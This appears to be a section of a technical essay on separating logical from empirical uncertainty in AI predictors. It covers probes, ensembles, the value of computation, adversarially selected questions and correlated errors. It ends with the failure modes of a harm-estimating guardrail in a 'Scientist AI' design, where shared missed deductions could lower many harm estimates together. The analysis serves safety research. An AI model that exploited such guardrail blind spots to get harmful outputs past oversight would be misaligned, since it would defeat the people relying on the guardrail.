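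A Predictor can sometimes give a good report without doing the missing computation. Suppose a remote digit of pi selects an urn with 80% or 20% red balls. The Predictor can work out that P_n must be 0.8 or 0.2 without computing the digit. If it gives the two values equal weight, it should report a variance of 0.09, which is the grouping loss for that question.

Reporting how much doubt is unfinished computation is harder when the Predictor does not recognise that there is anything to compute. Suppose it has to predict the next bit in each of 1,000 sequences, 700 produced by coin flips and 300 by simple programs whose rules it has not found. It cannot tell the two kinds apart, so for every sequence it answers 0.5 and gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that P_n is close to 0 or 1. That claim is true for 30% of the sequences, so the 0.3 is calibrated as well.

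The implied variance is about 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 for each sequence. This is the right average for the batch, so a user could estimate from the report how much the Predictor could improve overall. But the correct figure is 0 for each coin sequence and about 0.25 for each program sequence, so the user could not tell from the report which sequences extra computation would help with.

A Predictor could also be sure that P_n is near 0.5 for all 1,000 sequences and be wrong about 300 of them. The next bits would not reveal the mistake, because about half of them would be 1 either way. Epistemic caution partly protects against this, because a confident false claim about P_n violates it, provided the exact posterior settles such claims. But a Predictor that answered 0.5 to every statement about P_n would be perfectly cautious while wrongly implying, even for a fair coin, that its computation was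 unfinished.

To score these reports, a tester needs to know P_n, which is possible only for tractable families and for problems built from their answers. For example, the tester could ask for the probability that P_n is below 0.55 in a ProteinWorld problem, then compare the response with the calculated value of P_n. A good result would again apply only to similar problems.

Outside those families, extra computation can partly check a Predictor's report. If the first Predictor's report is right, further computation on the same evidence can improve its expected Brier score by at most 0.0025. An improvement of 0.1 over many such questions would show that its reports were wrong. The second Predictor's report is harder to refute, because a lack of improvement may only mean that the extra computation was still too short.

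### Predicting what a larger model would know

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) searched a small model's internal activity for signs of uncertainty that a larger model would not have. A small model may be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks the answer, and equally uncertain how to continue "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable.

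The researchers ran a small and a large model from the same family on the same text, mainly Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. They selected places where the small model was uncertain about the next word. They labelled this uncertainty as removable if the large model was almost certain of the next word, and as inherent in the text if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activity alone.

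Given one word of each kind, the probe ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time. A probe trained on Wikipedia did so more than 80% of the time on other types of text, such as computer code. The researchers compared words on which the small model was about equally unsure, so the probe could not succeed just by measuring how unsure the model was.

They also tried a method that needs no labels, in which they showed the small model one of its own candidate continuations and then repeated the prompt. A model that hasn't learned the relevant fact should tend to copy the candidate, while one that has learned that several continuations are reasonable should still spread its probability among them. The method predicted the larger model's confidence better than chance.

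Models in the same family share their training data, so the larger model's advantage comes mostly from storing and using that data better. The labels therefore mix facts that the small model never stored with answers it could have recalled or worked out by reasoning for longer.

The larger model's uncertainty can also come from unfinished computation, which Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge as a source of wrong labels. If neither model can compute a remote digit of pi, both are uncertain, and the uncertainty is wrongly labeled as inherent. A probe trained on such labels learns the same mistake. The researchers also left out words for which the larger model's uncertainty was intermediate, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

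Probes may work less well on unfinished calculations, since Kale's classifiers improved on the models' stated probabilities much less on mathematics questions than on factual ones.

If the labels came from the same model after longer reasoning, the probe would predict whether more computation would settle the question, with the stored facts held fixed. That would be closer to what a user wants to know. Exact posteriors from a tractable family would be better labels still, because they do not depend on any model's abilities.

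In their work on higher-order calibration, Ahdritz and colleagues note that anyone training a small model to imitate a large one can draw as many answers per question from the large model as they like. The small model could therefore learn to report how much the large model's probabilities vary among questions that the small model treats alike. With many draws, that report would be accurate on average for each such group, but only relative to the large model, so doubt that both models share would still look inherent to the question.

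### Why an ensemble can miss a skipped computation

A common way to estimate a model's own share of the doubt is to train several networks from different random starting points and see how much they disagree. In the standard version, the entropy of their average forecast divides into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Analysts usually read the first part as doubt inherent in the question and the second as doubt a better model could remove. The table shows three ways eight networks can average 0.5.

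| The eight forecasts | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Four of 0.1 and four of 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Four of 0 and four of 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the question is whether a string of 50 random bits has odd parity, all the doubt is logical, and the bottom row gives the correct split. But training pushes every network that cannot compute parity towards 0.5, so the ensemble produces the top row, which counts all the doubt as inherent. In world B, eight networks that had learned to read *k* but not to divide *N* by 30 would also all answer *k*/30, and training a hundred more would not help unless at least one of them learned to divide.

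Disagreement among networks reveals errors that differ between them, such as those caused by random starting points, but not errors they share because of their design, their training data or the difficulty of the problem. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, for example, scrambling the photographs almost tripled the eight networks' error but did not increase their disagreement.

Disagreement can also overstate how much of the doubt is unfinished computation. Eight networks that had each memorised different noise in their training data might give confident, conflicting forecasts for a fair coin. The ensemble would then produce the bottom row, although no computation could improve on a forecast of 0.5.

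Ensembles are often a substitute for a full Bayesian calculation over possible models, including those that do the division. Ahdritz and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee for such a calculation requires the true model to be among those considered and the Bayesian inference to be feasible, at least approximately. The second condition is more likely to fail when a forecaster has skipped a computation because it was too hard.

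## When does the source of the doubt change what one should do?

Someone who has to act at once on a calibrated forecast may not need to know where the doubt comes from. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator immediately. If she isn't, a ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A computer is working out the probability of respiratory failure from a large Bayesian network.

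Suppose that leaving the patient's respiratory failure untreated does 60 points of harm and ventilating her needlessly does 40. If the probability of failure is *p*, the expected harm is 40(1 − *p*) with the ventilator and 60*p* without it. These are equal at *p* = 0.4, so the doctors should use the ventilator when *p* is higher. At *p* = 0.5, the expected harm is 20 points with the ventilator and 30 without it.

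Horvitz and colleagues write φ for the probability the computer would report if it finished its calculation. Before the calculation finishes, φ might be known to be 0.5, or it might be equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each action's expected loss is linear in the probability, so an agent that must act now should use the average of φ. That average is 0.5 in both cases, so the ventilator's expected loss is 20 in both.

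*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that calibrated forecasts are enough for choosing the best action, provided that the person deciding knows nothing relevant that the model did not and the case comes from the population on which the model is calibrated.

The same applies to mathematical questions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider a choice between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Computing the digit is probably infeasible, and they argue that an agent unable to predict such digits better than chance should take the 0.6. Agents that meet their criterion of rationality learn to make this choice over a long series of similar choices, though they may get the early ones wrong.

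### Paying for thought or for evidence

Now suppose the doctors can wait. Finishing the computation adds a loss of 2 points from the delay, and a blood test that shows for certain whether she is in respiratory failure adds a loss of 15. The table gives the total expected loss for each course of action, and the forecast is 0.5 in every row.

| What φ might be (equal chances) | Act now | Finish computing, then act | Test, then act |
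|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 20 | 22 | 15 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 20 | 22 | 15 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 0 or 1 | 20 | 2 | 15 |

In the third row, the doctors would withhold the ventilator if the computation gave 0.2, for an expected loss of 12, and use it if the computation gave 0.8, for an expected loss of 8. The computation therefore lowers the average expected loss from 20 to 10. Horvitz and colleagues call this saving of 10 points the expected value of perfect computation. In the second row it is zero, although some of the doubt is logical, because 0.45 and 0.55 are both above the threshold of 0.4 and the doctors would use the ventilator either way. The test saves 20 points in every row. These savings don't count any loss from carrying out the computation or the test.

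The value of computation grew out of the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that Matheson applied the idea to computation two years later, and that I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later treated the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they valued a computation by how much it would improve the eventual decision if the reasoner continued optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

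The doctors need probabilities for the possible values of φ to know which row they are in. A Predictor that answered questions about its own exact posterior would supply these. Even a rough report can help. Suppose the doctors know only that finishing the computation gives 0 or 1 in 30% of such cases and leaves the forecast at 0.5 in the rest. They should compute first and order the test only if the forecast is still 0.5. Computing first costs 2 + 0.7 × 15 = 12.5 on average, less than the 15 for testing everyone.

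The computation can often stop early. Horvitz and colleagues used a method that keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on φ, and tried it on an intensive-care network with 37 variables. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Once the bounds are, say, 0.45 and 0.8, the doctors know to use the ventilator, and narrowing the bounds further would not change that decision.

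Deciding when to stop computing is harder without such bounds. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. If perfect information is worth 20 points and each computation carries a penalty of 0.5 points, the average is at most 40. A single case can take far more, because inconclusive results may leave the reasoner where it started, with the next computation worth as much as the first.

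Hay and colleagues show that the common shortcut of checking only whether the next step is worth taking tends to stop a reasoner too early, since changing a decision often takes several steps. For example, a forecast of the parity of 50 fair bits doesn't change until the last bit is read, so a reasoner that looked one step ahead would never begin. If reading each bit took 0.1 points off the score, reading all 50 would take off 5 points but could save 20.

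Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing computations optimally is intractable, and that a good reasoner would often do better not to try. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) notes that a language-model agent can use more computation estimating the value of another search than it would save by skipping the search. One way to avoid this is to measure the average benefit of extra computation in advance. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes randomly assigning reasoning budgets to a model and comparing its accuracy on the same questions, which is close to the test of adding computation while the evidence stays fixed.

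### When someone else picks the questions

One bookmaker sells tickets for about 17 cents that pay a dollar if the customer correctly predicts the roll of a fair die. Another sells tickets for 10 cents that pay a dollar if the customer correctly names a certain remote decimal digit of pi. If customers guess, both bookmakers break even in the long run.

Then a customer arrives with a computer, which can't predict the die but can compute the digits of pi. The customer buys only winning pi tickets, and the bookmaker loses 90 cents on each, or $900 on a thousand. The 10-cent price was calibrated over all the tickets anyone might buy, not over the ones this customer chooses.

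In general, let S be 1 if the customer selects a question. If the customer has only the evidence X that the bookmaker has, then

P(Y = 1 | q = *v*, S = 1) = E[p*(X) | q = *v*, S = 1].

For the die, p* equals the price on every ticket, so no way of selecting tickets can change the average. For pi, p* is 0 or 1, so the average among the selected tickets can be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster that always gives the exact posterior is therefore safe against anyone with the same evidence, no matter how much they compute. If a forecaster has grouping loss, calibration protects it only against people who know no more about p* than they can learn from the forecast when they select tickets.

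A bookmaker whose doubt is empirical can still lose to a customer with better evidence, such as one who has seen the die land. The bookmaker can prevent this by closing the betting before the roll. No similar precaution exists for pi, because its definition is public. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, more generally, a reasoner who has explored more of the logical consequences of someone's beliefs can sell that person a set of bets that is sure to lose.

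The bookmaker could treat each purchase as evidence. If 20% of customers have a computer and the rest guess, a ticket that someone wants to buy wins with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. But at 28 cents, customers who guess lose an average of 18 cents a ticket. If they leave, only customers with a computer remain, and the fair price rises to a dollar.

Cases may also be selected without hostile intent, as when a doctor consults a model only about patients she finds difficult to diagnose. The model's calibration over all patients is weak evidence of its calibration on these. Hullman and colleagues analyse a related problem, in which the doctor has information that the model lacks. Acting on the model's calibrated probability can then be worse than acting on her own judgement. They recommend forecasts that are calibrated given both the model's prediction and the doctor's. The doctor's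 advantage might also be that she has finished a calculation that the model has not.

### When forecasts fail together

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to each of 100 mathematical claims, which are all true if an unproved lemma is true and all false otherwise. An insurer pays out for each false claim and has reserves for 70 payments. The expected number of payments is 50, the same as if a separate coin flip decided each payment. But the chance of more than 70 payments is one in two, compared with about 1 in 60,000 for the coin flips.

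A joint forecast, which gives a probability to each combination of outcomes, can reveal this, but checking the forecasts one at a time cannot. Over many groups of claims, each with its own lemma, half the claims given 0.5 would be true, and the log score would be one bit per claim, as for coins. In a joint forecast, someone who treats the 100 claims as independent gives every combination a probability of 1/2^100 and scores 100 bits. Someone who recognises the common lemma gives 0.5 to "all true" and 0.5 to "all false", and scores 1 bit. The tester needs many lemmas, because 100 claims that share a lemma amount to a single trial, but two claims per lemma would be enough to show the difference.

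In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) compare two agents' beliefs about a coin. One believes it lands heads two-thirds of the time. The other believes it always lands on the same side, with a 2/3 chance that the side is heads. Both give tails a 1/3 chance on the next flip, but the first gives ten tails in a row a 1 in 59,049 chance, while the second still gives it 1/3.

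This difference can change which action is best. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a 0.5 chance of a reward. All but one behave like fair coins. The last either always gives a reward or never does. Over 100 rounds, an agent that sees no difference between the options expects 50 rewards if it keeps to one of the coins. An agent that tries the last option first, then stays with it if it gives a reward and switches to a coin if it doesn't, expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 49.5, or about 75.

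Wen and colleagues also bound the loss from an imperfect joint forecast. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the outcomes forecast, acting on the forecast yields a reward at most √(2*d*) lower than acting on the exact posterior, where *d* is the expected KL divergence between them in nats. If *d* is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. The bound is hard to use because one cannot tell from outcomes how large *d* is. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a set of simulated problems, learning methods differed clearly when they had to predict ten outcomes jointly.

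A joint forecast can show doubt that several questions share, whatever its source. For example, a hundred houses beside one river can flood together, and doubt about whether they will is empirical. The source still determines what would reduce the doubt. Proving the lemma would settle all 100 claims at once, so a proof that used 50 points could be worthwhile even if settling each claim were worth only 2. More votes from the same model may add little if they repeat one mistake. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the value of another vote from the same model with the value of a proposal from a different model, under a single budget.

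### A guardrail's threshold

In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the harm an output might cause before the system releases it. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases the output with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the output if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, if releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.005, the log-odds rise by about 1.6.

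A simpler version, in which abstaining causes no harm, has the same form as the ventilator decision. If releasing a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the guardrail should withhold any answer whose probability of harm is above 0.001. It therefore withholds an answer with a forecast of 0.5, whether the doubt is empirical or logical. If the exact posterior is 0, users lose a useful answer that further computation could recover.

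Unfinished computation is a more serious problem when the forecast is below the threshold for withholding an answer. Suppose the Predictor gives a harm probability of 0.0005 to each of a large group of requests, and the exact posterior is 0.1 for 0.5% of them and 0 for the rest. The forecasts are calibrated, and a guardrail that must act on them immediately should release every answer. If the computation were finished first, the guardrail could withhold only the risky answers. Under the trade-off above, the average benefit per request would be about half the loss from withholding one answer, which might justify much more computation.

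The figure of 0.0005 also holds only for the mix of requests used to measure it. With another mix, the rate of harm in this group could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Similarly, the convergence assumption makes large errors rare only over the distribution of queries it specifies. A safety margin has to cover errors on the requests that actually arrive, so developers should test the guardrail on requests that others have selected as well as on a random sample.

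Shared errors matter when the guardrail checks each output separately. If it releases 2,000 answers, each with a 0.0005 probability of being harmful, the expected number of harmful answers is 1. If the harms are independent, the chance of more than ten is about 1 in 100 million. If all 2,000 answers rely on the same unproved assumption and are harmful only if it is false, the chance that every answer is harmful is 1 in 2,000.

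The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues relies on the premises that coordinated underestimates of harm are rare among possible Predictors and that nothing in training favours them. But if the Predictor misses the same deduction in many requests, that could lower many of its estimates of harm together without any hidden goal.

The exact posterior assigns probabilities to combinations of statements, so the guardrail could also use the probability that more than ten answers in a batch will cause harm. Developers could score these forecasts on simulated batches with known outcomes, including some in which all the answers depend on one assumption.
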